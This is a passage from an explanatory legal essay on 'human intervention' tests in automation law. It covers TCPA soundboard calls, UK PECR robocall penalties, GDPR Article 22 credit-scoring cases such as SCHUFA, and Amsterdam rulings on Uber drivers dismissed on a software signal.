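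The association's members said they had built their businesses on the 2009 letter, but the D.C. Circuit had little sympathy for them. Call Assistant had never told staff that agents would take several calls at once, and nobody in the industry corrected the record over the next seven years. A company that relied on the letter while doing something the letter did not describe had no grounds to complain. This seems fair on the facts. The case also shows why a legal test based on how closely a person attends to a machine is hard to apply, since the regulator had only the company's account of that until enough people complained.

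### Braver v. NorthStar and the FCC

Consumers can sue under the TCPA's rule on artificial or prerecorded voices, and letters from FTC staff do not decide those lawsuits. After Yodel called Robert Braver to sell home alarms for a company called NorthStar, he sued both companies on behalf of himself and a class of other call recipients.

In July 2019, the US District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma ruled for Braver in *Braver v. NorthStar Alarm Services, LLC*. The court found that Yodel's soundboard calls required consent and that Yodel had violated the Act, and it held NorthStar liable for calls made on its behalf, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Yodel Petition Comments*. In November the court refused to reconsider, apart from correcting one sentence in a footnote. Yodel later settled with the class after three years of "hard fought litigation", according to the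 *Motion for Final Approval of Class Settlement*.

Both companies also took the question to the FCC. NorthStar had petitioned before it lost in court. Yodel petitioned two months afterwards, while defending at least three other suits, and asked for a retroactive waiver if the FCC rejected its reading. In December 2020 the FCC's consumer bureau ruled against them, concluding that a soundboard call uses a prerecorded voice even though a live agent selects the clips.

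### The voice and the person who chooses it

The industry's best argument is that a person makes every choice in a soundboard call, in real time and in response to what the customer has just said, so playing a clip is a way of speaking. The Soundboard Association pointed out that the software provides work for people whom customers might otherwise struggle to understand because of an accent or a disability. For an agent who cannot speak clearly, the recording serves much the same purpose as a voice.

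The Act's history also gives the argument some support, because an attentive agent handling one call with a good set of clips avoids much of what the 1991 Senate committee disliked about recordings. Mondaq's *Does Use of Soundboard Technology Violate the TCPA* adds that earlier FCC decisions seem to have been meant for entirely recorded calls, not recorded segments within an otherwise live call.

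Consumer groups replied that the statute's restrictions depend on the kind of voice used and contain no exception for recordings played by a person. On their reading, a sentence an actor recorded earlier is prerecorded even if a human operator plays it during the call. Saunders (2019), writing for a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, treated NorthStar's petition as a request to escape explicit requirements.

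The consumer groups have the stronger argument on the text. The industry's argument also depends on the agent listening attentively, which an agent with several calls open is not doing. But a literal reading would also count as a prerecorded message the thirty-second recording of contract terms that an agent plays, to be sure of getting them right, after talking to a customer in her own voice for ten minutes. Her call has little in common with the ones Congress was worried about.

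In Collins, one of the clicking cases, a worker who could not refuse or skip a number did enough to take a call outside the autodialer rule. A soundboard operator exercises more judgment, choosing every sentence the customer hears, yet the call stays under the voice rule. The amount of human judgment explains neither result. Courts and regulators had read a human intervention test into the definition of an autodialer, but nobody succeeded in reading one into "prerecorded voice".

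State attorneys general later relied on this precedent for AI. As JD Supra reports, a coalition of them advised the FCC to treat software that simulates a human voice the same as soundboard, and the FCC's 2024 ruling placed AI voices under the same consent rule. Soundboard companies had already argued that their systems converse in real time, much as a live agent would. Supporters of AI agents may make the same argument, but the soundboard companies had a stronger basis for it because their calls involved an actual live agent.

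### "Not live speech" in the United Kingdom

The UK implemented the EU's ePrivacy Directive through the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations 2003, known as PECR. Regulation 19 requires prior consent for marketing that consists of "recorded matter" and goes out through an automated calling system. The ICO's *Monetary Penalty Notice* (2025), issued by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, quotes the definition. An automated calling system is one capable of doing two things:

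- "automatically initiating a sequence of calls to more than one destination", following instructions stored in it; and
- "transmitting sounds which are not live speech" to at least some of the people called.

The UK definition omits the Directive's phrase "without human intervention". As written, it covers a soundboard call if the system can dial by itself, even though a human operator plays the clips, because they are recorded and not live speech.

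In August 2025 the ICO penalised two companies that both used the software and had shared a director, Mathew Terry. Home Improvement Marketing, based in Pembrokeshire, sought customers for solar panels, and Green Spark Energy, based in Durham, offered loft insulation. According to the ICO's *Warning over robo calls as energy firms fined half a million pounds* (2025), people who answered thought they were talking to "Jo, Helen or Ian" from the UK, but agents abroad were playing lines recorded by voice actors. One man who complained about Green Spark was 91 and had cancer, and his wife had advanced Alzheimer's.

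In March 2024, officers investigating Home Improvement Marketing searched Terry's home and found messages telling staff in Pakistan to call particular postcodes using a predictive dialler. The call centre sold the resulting leads, which Terry and his staff called "bites", for £20 each. Some of the people called realised they were hearing recordings, and one complained of a bad robocall with "clipping of voice clips". Others clearly did not, including one who thought she recognised the woman's voice from earlier calls and another who objected that the caller had talked over him. Terry told the ICO he had no idea that automated calls were against the regulations, but his laptop contained a document setting out the rules and penalties.

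The ICO found that the company had broken regulations 19 and 24, the second of which requires callers to identify themselves. It treated the avatar system as evidence that the breach was deliberate, because the system hid who was calling and for whom. The notice describes the calls as "automated" throughout and does not discuss whether it matters that people played the clips. Home Improvement Marketing made no representations in its defence, so nobody argued the point. The ICO lists the company among those that courts have since wound up at the ICO's request.

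Jon Baines, a British data protection specialist, has asked what follows from the missing words. A company could argue that because regulation 19 exists to implement the Directive, and soundboard calls involve constant human intervention, a court should read the regulation as excluding them. But the Directive let each country choose between consent and an opt-out for other kinds of marketing call, so the UK could require consent for soundboard calls even if they did not use "automatic calling machines" in the Directive's sense. That reply seems fairly strong, although the 2025 penalties did not test it.

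The UK definition also has gaps. If agents dialled each number by hand on ordinary telephones and then played the same clips, the calls would not meet the first half of the definition. The consent rule would then not protect the household, even though the call would sound identical. A clicker system might also avoid the rule, unless it was capable of dialling unaided. In Arrangement C, an AI voice composes its sentences as it goes, so they are probably not live speech, but it is less clear that they are "recorded matter". In *Hello, is it generative voice AI you're looking for*, SMB asks whether regulation 19 covers such tools at all.

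### Thermotech and the opt-out register

A third penalty, in May 2026, involved similar software but apparently a different rule. Thermotech Wall and Loft Surveys called people about insulation and "often" used avatar software through overseas call centres, according to the ICO's *Two home improvement companies fined £370,000 for nuisance calls targeting vulnerable people* (2026). The ICO reportedly penalised the company under regulation 21, which prohibits unsolicited marketing calls to numbers on the Telephone Preference Service, the UK's opt-out register, unless the person has agreed to them.

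The ICO's *Thermotech Wall and Loft Surveys Ltd* (2026), a summary of the enforcement notice, describes calls to numbers that had been on the register for more than 28 days. It does not name the regulation, but the description matches the breach of regulation 21 in the ICO's *TMAC Ltd* (2026), which concerns another company. The figures for Green Spark below come from the ICO's *Green Spark Energy Ltd* (2025).

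| Company | Period | Calls counted | Complaints | Penalty | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home Improvement Marketing | May–August 2023 | 2,449,380 automated calls | 274 | £300,000 | Regulation 19 |
| Green Spark Energy | May 2023–May 2024 | 9,587,050 automated calls | 497 | £250,000 | Regulation 19 |
| Thermotech | October 2024–March 2025 | 575,062 calls to numbers on the register | 132 | £240,000 | Apparently regulation 21 |

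The call totals are not comparable because the ICO's regulation 19 totals include every automated call made without consent, while the Thermotech figure includes only calls to people on the register. The penalties work out at about 12p a call for Home Improvement Marketing, under 3p for Green Spark and 42p for Thermotech, but these differences do not show that the ICO now takes calls to registered numbers more seriously.

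The announcements do not explain why the ICO applied regulation 21 rather than regulation 19, but there are ordinary explanations. If Thermotech only "often" used the software, some of its calls were presumably live, and regulation 19 would not have covered those. A breach of regulation 21 is also easier to prove, because investigators can compare call records with the register without establishing what voice anyone heard. The ICO also had messages in which a director encouraged an overseas call centre to dial registered numbers. The ICO still calls the software "robo-call" software in its announcement, so there is no sign that it has changed its mind about soundboard.

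The choice matters most to people who have never joined the register, because Regulation 19 protects them from soundboard calls they have not agreed to, while the register rule does not protect them. More of them may soon learn which rule applies. *Complaints about ‘robo calls’ using automated voice triple in three months* (Wise, 2026) reports that the ICO is investigating a rise in automated calls, some of which may be meant to trick people into joining WhatsApp groups or giving away personal information.

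## Credit refusals and the phrase "based solely on automated processing", 2016–2026

A person who is refused a loan usually gets a short letter, which need not show whether an employee or a program made the decision. Her rights under EU law depend on which it was. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and in application since May 2018, restricts only decisions that a machine makes on its own.

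### Article 22 and the clerk who signs

The article protects people against decisions "based solely on automated processing", a term that includes profiling, if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them to a similar degree. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice divided this into three conditions, and a case must meet all of them:

1. There is a "decision".
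2. It rests solely on automated processing.
3. It has legal effects for the person or affects her in a similarly significant way.

The Court read the right as a ban, so a company can break it even if nobody objects. A company may automate a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if an EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A company relying on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the result and have a human intervene. It must also tell the person that it uses automated decision-making and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

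All of this depends on the second condition. If the bank employee's confirming click in arrangement E counts as human involvement, the bank needs no exception and owes none of these safeguards. The applicant is then worse off than someone refused by software alone, who can at least demand that a person look at her case.

European data protection regulators tried to close this gap in joint guidelines, first published in draft in 2017. They wrote that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and that someone who routinely applies automatic profiles without influencing the result does not count as human involvement. The review has to be more than a token gesture, so the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

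The employee in arrangement E fails that standard if he cannot overrule the software, and probably also if he sees only a mark and a score. But a bank could give him full formal authority and the whole file, yet allow him only forty seconds for each case, which is too short for anyone to consider all the relevant data. The guidelines set no minimum time and include no test of how often reviewers disagree with the software.

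They also do not bind courts, and one German appeal court asked for less. In OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), the judges agreed that a merely formal role is not enough and that the person needs the necessary information and competence. But they thought it sufficient for her to pick out the results that look implausible. A clerk who skims a day's refusals for oddities might satisfy that test, and would hardly satisfy the guidelines. (The UK has since written "meaningful human involvement" into its own version of the law, as Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions* shows.)

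### SCHUFA and the bank

The Court of Justice considered the case of a German woman, identified in the judgment as OQ. A lender had refused her a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit bureau. SCHUFA sells companies scores that estimate how likely a person is to pay, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved.

OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It said its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020, and she challenged the rejection in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which put the question to the Court of Justice.

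Banks had long referred refused customers to SCHUFA, which referred them back to the bank. Hubrig (2026) compares this to ping-pong in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a commentary for the German news site netzpolitik.org. SCHUFA could correctly say that it had refused nobody a loan, and the bank that it had calculated no score. But if only the bank's refusal was a decision, SCHUFA had no duty to explain itself under Article 22. The bank might have such a duty, but it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

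The Court closed this gap by treating the score itself as a decision. It reasoned that the word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. It dealt with the second condition in a single paragraph, treating it as undisputed because SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling. On the third, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused consumer loans "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. So when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating that score is itself an automated decision, which the law prohibits unless an exception applies.

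The Court's approach largely removes the bank employee from the analysis. On the older reading, the employee's click meant that the refusal was not based solely on automated processing. The Court looked at an earlier step, in which no employee took part, so it did not have to decide whether the employee's role was meaningful. The employee's conduct matters only as evidence of how closely the bank follows the score.

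Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding, so a court with different evidence could reach a different result. The Court was concerned with cases that involve three parties. If the bank in arrangement E wrote its own scoring software, it holds all the information and could explain the refusal itself, so the gap that worried the Court does not arise. The judgment does not establish that the "decline" mark is the decision, though one could still argue that it is.

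The Court also did not explain how strongly a lender must draw on a score. It used "draws strongly" and "determining role" as though they meant the same thing and gave no threshold for either. It left open who has to prove that the lender relied on the score, and German courts then dealt with that question for nearly three years.

### Decisions in stages

In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), the British academics Reuben Binns and Michael Veale had already doubted that Article 22 could handle such decisions. They examined processes that combine automated and manual stages and described five complications.

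One problem is selective automation. A lender's software might approve the best applications, refuse the worst tenth and send the rest to experienced loan officers. The process as a whole involves plenty of human judgment, but the applicants in the worst tenth get none. An average of human involvement across all applicants would hide this.

Early stages can also keep cases from reaching later ones. If software decides which applications reach a loan officer, she may judge those carefully but never see the ones it held back. Binns and Veale asked which stage counts as "the decision", and warned that focusing on the last stage may distract from earlier ones. Their remaining complication is that the same step may greatly affect one applicant but not another. It is unclear whether the law should consider a step's potential effects or its actual ones.

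The SCHUFA judgment addressed one pattern, in which a later stage mostly follows an earlier score, and treated the score as the decision. The classification therefore depends on what lenders do with the score. If SCHUFA computed the same number in the same way for two lenders and only one followed it, only the calculation for that lender would be a prohibited decision. SCHUFA may not know which lenders follow its scores. Binns and Veale expected courts to struggle to find clear and consistent readings for many realistic cases, and German courts did struggle.

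### What the applicant can find out

A second judgment, in February 2025, addressed what the company must explain once Article 22 applies. The case arose from a mobile phone contract in Austria that would have cost about €10 a month. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the operator refused the customer after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which then cited business secrets and gave her only limited information about how it had assessed her.

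The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and of the result in her case. According to a summary by Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every processing step would be enough, because she could not understand them. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A bureau could say, for example, that she would have passed if she had paid one particular bill on time. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed material to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

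For an applicant this is probably the most useful thing Article 22 offers, since she can't contest a refusal she doesn't understand. But the guarantee covers only automated decisions, so a lender or bureau can dispute it by arguing that no such decision took place. In the United States, lenders must give reasons for a refusal whether or not a machine made it. Enforcement can also be slow. PPC Land reports that an Austrian court applied the new standard to a credit agency in May 2025, on a complaint from December 2018.

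### A refusal within a minute

The clearest application of these judgments came from the Austrian authority in September 2025. On 17 October 2023, a service company filled in an online form to get its client a household energy contract with the supplier Unsere Wasserkraft. Within a single minute, the client received an e-mail welcoming him as a new customer and another rejecting him because of his credit rating.

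The supplier had queried KSV1870, an Austrian credit bureau, whose "RiskIndicator" rises with the risk of non-payment. The client said his score was 403, and a later letter from the supplier suggested that it refused everyone who scored 400 or above. KSV1870 argued, as SCHUFA had, that it merely passed on information. According to heise's *Schufa ruling sets a precedent*, the bureau said its probabilities do not significantly influence its customers' decisions.

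The authority found that no person could have checked the documents, queried the database, made the decision and written the message in a minute, and the supplier admitted that nobody had. Both companies had therefore made an automated decision, the bureau by calculating the score and the supplier by acting on it. The authority found one decision lawful and the other unlawful.

The authority found that the supplier had not broken Article 22, because automation was necessary for entering into contracts. The supplier received between 6,000 and 10,000 applications a month. Even at the lower figure, and at a conservative 30 minutes per file, human checks would have taken 3,000 hours a month, the work of about 18 full-time employees. The client had also been able to put his case afterwards, and the supplier had then offered him a different tariff. KSV1870 had acted unlawfully because it had no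 contract with him, no consent from him and no law authorising its scoring. The authority banned it from scoring him for automated decisions without his consent. It also found that both companies had failed to tell him about the automation, and ordered them to explain it.

It is a little strange that the company that turned the man away was allowed to automate while the one that supplied the number was not. The supplier justified automation by the volume of its business, though the ability to process thousands of people cheaply is one reason automated decisions were worrying in the first place. The European guidelines had accepted a similar argument for an employer with tens of thousands of job applications, so the authority's reasoning was not new.

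A regulator facing arrangement E could use the same arithmetic. If 30 minutes is a low estimate for a real credit check, a clerk who confirms a refusal every minute is not carrying out a real check. The authority did not draw this conclusion because its case involved no clerk.

The supplier had also argued that the refusal did the client no significant harm, because he found energy elsewhere. The authority disagreed because he had spent time and money and ended up with a worse deal, and because the contract concerned a basic need. Three months earlier, the Nuremberg court had applied a narrower test, asking whether the service was unavailable on the market even on clearly worse terms. The Austrian client would probably have lost on that test. noyb (2025), the privacy organisation that represented him, said the decision was not final and that it expected the companies to appeal.

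The same month, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000. The company's software had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit ratings. The HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) explains that the offence was the company's failure to inform them adequately when they asked why. The announcement does not describe the automatic refusals themselves as illegal. The company accepted the fine, which the authority had reduced considerably because the company cooperated. In both cases the machine had plainly acted alone, so neither authority had to decide how much human involvement would have been enough.

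### Who has to prove that the score decided

German claimants mostly sued the credit bureau SCHUFA, and their cases depended on how the lender had used the score. Neither the claimant nor SCHUFA could see the lender's files.

At first, some trial courts were generous to claimants. The regional court in Leipzig held in 2024 that an abstract risk that lenders would rely on a score was enough, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), LG Bayreuth presumed that a lender that pays for a score relies on it, unless the bureau shows otherwise, and awarded the claimant €3,000.

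Appeal courts required evidence about the particular refusal. The claimant in Nuremberg lost on the evidence, even though the bureau had given three banks scores that put the probability of his meeting his obligations at between about 2 and 4 percent. One bank had denied him an overdraft, but the bureau had also told it about two payment defaults and an entry in the public register of debtors, which would normally deter a bank even without a score. Another had refused him a property loan, but the bureau had apparently sent that bank register entries and no score.

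The judges added that a lender needs to know an applicant's income and assets, which the bureau does not hold. They put the burden of proof on the claimant, because the bureau knew no more about the banks' procedures than he did. That is fair to the bureau, but it requires the person with the least information to prove what happened inside a bank. In OLG Bamberg (2026), the claimant could offer only a vague suspicion about a tenancy that had fallen through, and the court rejected his claim too.

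On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice changed the burden of proof. If SCHUFA sends a company a score and the company promptly refuses the contract, courts will presume that the score was the reason. Hubrig calls this a lightning-and-thunder rule. The applicant no longer has to produce the company's internal papers.

SCHUFA nevertheless celebrated the rulings. *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (Hesse, 2026) reports that the federal court set aside four judgments against the company and sent the cases back, so for the time being SCHUFA did not have to give the claimants any more information. The Dresden appeal court had wanted SCHUFA to disclose the weights of its criteria more or less on request. The federal court held that SCHUFA owes this deeper explanation only after a score has noticeably affected a contract.

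Hubrig objects that this makes the right to know useful only for limiting damage afterwards. Someone planning to apply for a mortgage next year can't find out in detail what is lowering her score until a bank has refused her. The objection is a good one as policy, but the ruling follows fairly naturally from the SCHUFA judgment. If a score becomes a decision only when somebody relies on it, there is no automated decision to explain before then.

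The presumption would have suited the Austrian energy client's case. It helps less in arrangement E, where the refusal may arrive days later with an employee's name on it. A lender might also weaken the presumption by delaying the letter.

Since spring 2026, SCHUFA has been phasing in a new score built from twelve criteria, which it advertises as more transparent. In questions that Germany's federal government answered in May (Bundesregierung, 2026), members of parliament complained that people still depend on a method that is hard to follow.

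Germany has also added a provision on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which took effect on 20 November 2026 alongside changes that implement an EU directive on consumer credit. It is meant to use the second exception in Article 22, which lets national law authorise automated decisions if that law includes safeguards. The earlier German provision covered only the use of scores, and the Wiesbaden court doubted that it could authorise creating them. Bitkom (2026), a trade association for the digital industry, supported the aim but said the February draft failed to create legal certainty, and objected to its complete ban on using address data.

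If the new section proves valid, a German credit bureau has less need to argue that its score is not a decision, because it can accept that the score is one and rely on the authorisation. The duty to explain and the applicant's right to have a person intervene would still apply.

### Giving the score less weight

Lenders that fall outside this authorisation, or that want to avoid Article 22 altogether, can instead try to keep the score from playing a "determining role". PayTechLaw advises them to show that they assess the whole application and that the score plays only a supporting part. It also advises them to document how much weight the score carries, and perhaps also the involvement of a person.

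This can be read as a legitimate way to avoid the rule. The Court of Justice made the rule depend on how strongly the lender draws on the score, so a lender that gives the score little weight falls outside the rule as stated. The Nuremberg judges took that view, holding that a bureau makes no decision if the score is one criterion among several and the recipient is really free to depart from it. The change may also benefit borrowers. German law already expects banks to look at income and assets before they grant consumer loans, and a bank that does so will sometimes lend to a person with a poor score and a good salary.

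The other reading is that giving the score less weight changes little. The Wiesbaden court's finding was about what banks did, so a low weight in a policy document doesn't help a lender if nearly everyone with a bad score is still refused. The same is true if a lender counts the score for only a tenth of its assessment but rejects everyone below a minimum score before considering anything else, because the score alone decides those refusals.

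Some cases remain hard even when a lender honestly reduces the score's weight. Suppose a lender gives up to 80 points for income, assets and existing debts and up to 20 for the bureau's score, and requires 60 to approve a loan. An applicant gets 48 points for her finances and 6 for her score, so she misses by 6. The score makes up only a fifth of the formula, but a good one would have got her the loan. If a court looks at the lender's refusals as a group, as the Court of Justice seems to have done, the score may not have played a determining role. If it starts from her own refusal, as the German presumption does, she has a decent argument that the score did, though the other side can point to the 80 points that don't depend on the bureau.

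If software adds up those points and sends the letter, the lender's own refusal is based solely on automated processing, however little the bureau's score contributed. Giving the score less weight may release the bureau from Article 22, but the lender would still need either an exception or a person who really decides. The credit cases contain little about what that person must do. Courts in Amsterdam have examined this more closely in disputes over platforms shutting down drivers' accounts.

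## Platform workers dismissed on a software signal, 2021–2026

Uber gave two Amsterdam courts much the same explanation of how it had closed four drivers' accounts for fraud. The district court accepted it in March 2021, and the court of appeal rejected most of it in April 2023. The drivers and the review process were the same, so the rulings differed because the courts expected Uber to prove different things.

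The law firm BDK Advokati describes the process in *Uber judgment*:

1. Software called ERAF checked for fraud using dozens of rules and sent a signal when it found something suspicious.
2. Members of Uber's operational risk team examined the signal. Internal protocols told them to look at other facts and circumstances too, in order to confirm or rule out fraud.
3. Two members of the team made the final decision to close the account.

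This is arrangement E with a driver's income at stake instead of a loan. On paper it is a fairly strong version, because both employees had to agree, according to the Dutch law firm De Clercq. The bank employee, by contrast, works alone and sees only a mark and a score.

### Uncontested statements in 2021

The four drivers argued that software had dismissed them, which Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits, and asked Uber to explain how the software worked. The district court found that Uber's staff had intervened meaningfully, so the drivers had no right to that explanation.

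The court had not tested Uber's account. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that Dutch civil procedure treats a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it, and that the drivers did not contest what Uber said about its risk team. It would have been hard for them to contest it in any detail, because the reviewers worked inside the company and Uber had told three of the drivers that they had committed fraud without saying what they had done. The drivers' unions later complained that the court had put too much of the burden of proof on workers, according to Pitane Blue.

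About two weeks earlier, Uber had lost a separate case by default. Six other drivers sued over their dismissals and Uber did not appear, according to Brave New Europe's *In a landmark case, an Amsterdam court overturns the automated firing*. The court treated those dismissals as solely automated and ordered Uber to restore the accounts within a week. IAPP reports that Uber objected to the default judgment as "automatic and not considered". Neither ruling contains much detail about what Uber's reviewers did.

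Drivers for Ola, a rival company, did better in challenging the financial penalties its software imposed for rides it classed as invalid. In March 2021, the district court held that these penalties were automated decisions with a significant effect and ordered Ola to explain the main criteria behind them. Ola's systems for assigning rides and detecting irregularities did not qualify, because the drivers had not shown that the effects were serious enough.

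### "A purely symbolic act"

On appeal, the judges wanted to know how the reviewers had affected each decision. Uber said that staff in Kraków had investigated every case by hand, but it could not show that their work was "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling. Uber gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and used that conversation to decide whether to close the account.

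For three of the drivers, the court found no sign that anyone at Uber had contacted them or let them give their side. It held that Uber had dismissed them by solely automated means and had broken Article 22. The fourth driver lost because Uber said it had interviewed him before closing his account, he did not dispute this, and the judges thought it plausible enough that a person had really intervened.

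| Amsterdam ruling | Evidence about the people involved | Whose evidence fell short | Solely automated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default judgment, February 2021 | None, as Uber did not appear | Uber's | Yes |
| District court, March 2021 | Two risk-team employees had to agree | The drivers' | No |
| Court of appeal, 2023, three drivers | Same team, with no sign of contact with the driver | Uber's | Yes |
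| Court of appeal, 2023, fourth driver | Same team, after an interview | The driver's | No |

The court found only that Uber had not shown what the team in Kraków contributed. It did not find that the team was incompetent or powerless, and a company with an identical team and better records might have won. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) goes further than the ruling, arguing that a reviewer must be able to understand the software's output, hear the person affected and reach a different conclusion, and that Uber's reviewers plainly failed this test.

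Putting the burden of proof on Uber seems right because it employed the reviewers and kept the files, whereas the German credit bureau could not see how the banks made their decisions.

What a company must prove is less clear. Mike cites the legal scholar Claudio Sarra's proposal that a person must have intervened in the particular case in a way that would have altered the outcome. Taken literally, this would make a decision automated whenever a reviewer correctly confirmed the software's finding. A reviewer who spends a day establishing that a driver flagged for fraud did commit it has reviewed the case, even though the outcome is the same. The share of flagged drivers whom reviewers clear (the override rate) would be better evidence, although a low rate could also mean that the software is usually right.

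The interview is weaker evidence of human judgment than the fourth driver's result suggests, because an employee can call a driver, listen politely and then confirm the software's signal. But it does leave a record that a court can check, and it can bring out facts missing from the software's data, such as that a cousin had borrowed the phone.

The fourth driver also lost his claim to an explanation. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) points out that the court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions, although the text of the GDPR allows a broader reading and the Austrian data protection authority had adopted one in 2020.

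The other three were entitled to know which factors Uber had considered and roughly how much each had counted. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had still not complied in two of their cases and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day. Uber cited trade secrets and maintained that human teams had reviewed the decisions, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*.

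### People who set the rules in advance

In 2021, Portugal's data protection authority considered a similar question about a university's plan to use software that watched students through their webcams during exams and scored the likelihood that they were cheating. The university argued that professors would make the decisions. According to Mike, the authority replied that professors with no guidance on how to interpret a score would tend to confirm it. Uber said its reviewers did have protocols, so they might have met the Portuguese authority's standard while failing the Amsterdam court's. Because the Portuguese authority was judging a plan, it could consider only whether reviewers would be equipped to disagree with the software, whereas the Amsterdam judges were reviewing actual dismissals and could ask for proof.

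In Italy, the food delivery company Foodinho argued that its system's decisions were not solely automated because employees had configured the parameters by hand. The data protection authority, the Garante, rejected this argument in June 2021. Once running, the system applied the rules to each rider without anyone considering the case.

The Garante was surely right about this, because someone writes every program, and the Second Circuit's point about the "on" switch applies equally to choosing the settings.

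The Garante also examined Deliveroo's system for ranking riders, which determined who could get the busiest delivery slots. It found that this was automated decision-making under Article 22, even though each slot had little effect on its own. A company can easily have a person review a dismissal, which happens once, but can hardly have one review every slot offered to every rider. A rider whose ranking keeps falling may lose most of her income without anybody deciding to dismiss her. According to Rechtspraak, the Dutch courts' website, a foundation called WIE International makes a similar complaint about Uber in a Dutch collective action, claiming that Uber's software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human intervention.

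### Suspended first, reviewed later

Uber's risk team reviewed cases after the software had flagged them, and by then the driver might already be locked out. In 2021 the district court had treated such temporary suspensions as too easily reversed to fall under Article 22.

The Dutch data protection authority took a stricter view in August 2026, when it fined Uber €824,990,000 over events between 2018 and 2022. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Software had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The French authority, CNIL, passed on the complaints, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention".

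Uber has appealed. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Uber says that its fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent removals. The two sides therefore disagree about whether permanent removals were automated, at least for drivers with low ratings. On suspensions, they disagree more about whether a short one matters. A few days without work might matter a lot to a driver who pays for his car by the week.

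The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being", in a statement quoted by PPC Land. That is a rather low standard compared with the authority's own draft from March 2025, which asked for reviewers who have real power to overrule the software and use that power when a case warrants it.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, deals with these disputes more directly. It covers people who find work through apps and similar platforms. The EU has about 43 million such workers, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The directive's rules on software protect the self-employed as well as employees, so drivers don't first have to prove they are employees.

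The Directive defines automated decision-making systems as systems platforms use to take "or support" decisions that significantly affect workers, including decisions about pay, access to work and the closing of accounts. The words "or support" remove the main advantage of the argument Uber made in Amsterdam. If software flags a driver and two employees then dismiss him, the software has at least supported the decision, however careful their review. The platform must explain the decision, name a contact person he can discuss it with, and give him written reasons no later than the day it takes effect. He can also ask for a review and must get an answer within two weeks. Under this definition, the fourth driver in Amsterdam would have been entitled to an explanation despite his interview.

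A separate rule requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. Because the rule covers suspensions, a platform could not defend an automatic block by saying it lasted only a weekend.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write all this into national law, and only four met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws by 1 December. The fourth appears to be Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About half of the others were debating bills. France was still drafting its law, and in Germany the Bundesrat, which represents the states, had recently had to ask the government for a draft (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026, *Employees without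 Employers*).

The delay matters because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. Until a country passes its own law, a driver there generally cannot use the Directive against Uber and must rely on the GDPR, whose rule on automated decisions still covers only those based "solely" on automated processing.

### Whether a person who must decide will decide

Requiring a human decision could bring back rubber-stamping, because a platform can comply most cheaply by hiring someone to approve account closures without examining them. The Directive does not define what taking a decision involves, and it sets no minimum time for a case or share of cases in which reviewers should disagree with the software. If software flags 2,000 drivers a day and ten people review them in eight-hour shifts, each reviewer has 200 cases and less than two and a half minutes for each.

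The rule on suspensions may add to this pressure. If software detects at 3 a.m. that a stranger is driving under someone else's account, waiting until the office opens could endanger passengers. Platforms will need staff on duty at all hours, and those staff will have good reason to block the account before they review the case.

A platform could also argue that the rule requires a human being but doesn't include the word "meaningful". A similar argument succeeded in Collins, the US clicker case. European courts would probably reject it, because the Amsterdam court of appeal already discounted merely symbolic review under Article 22, which doesn't contain the word either. No court has yet ruled on the Directive's version.

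Nominal human review would at least help a platform less under the Directive than it did under the GDPR. In the 2021 case, the involvement of two employees in Kraków was enough to take the dismissals outside Article 22 and deprive the drivers of an explanation. Under the Directive, a nominal reviewer may satisfy the rule on human decisions, but the platform still owes the driver reasons and a review. If those reasons only repeat the software's signal, the driver can use them as evidence in court.

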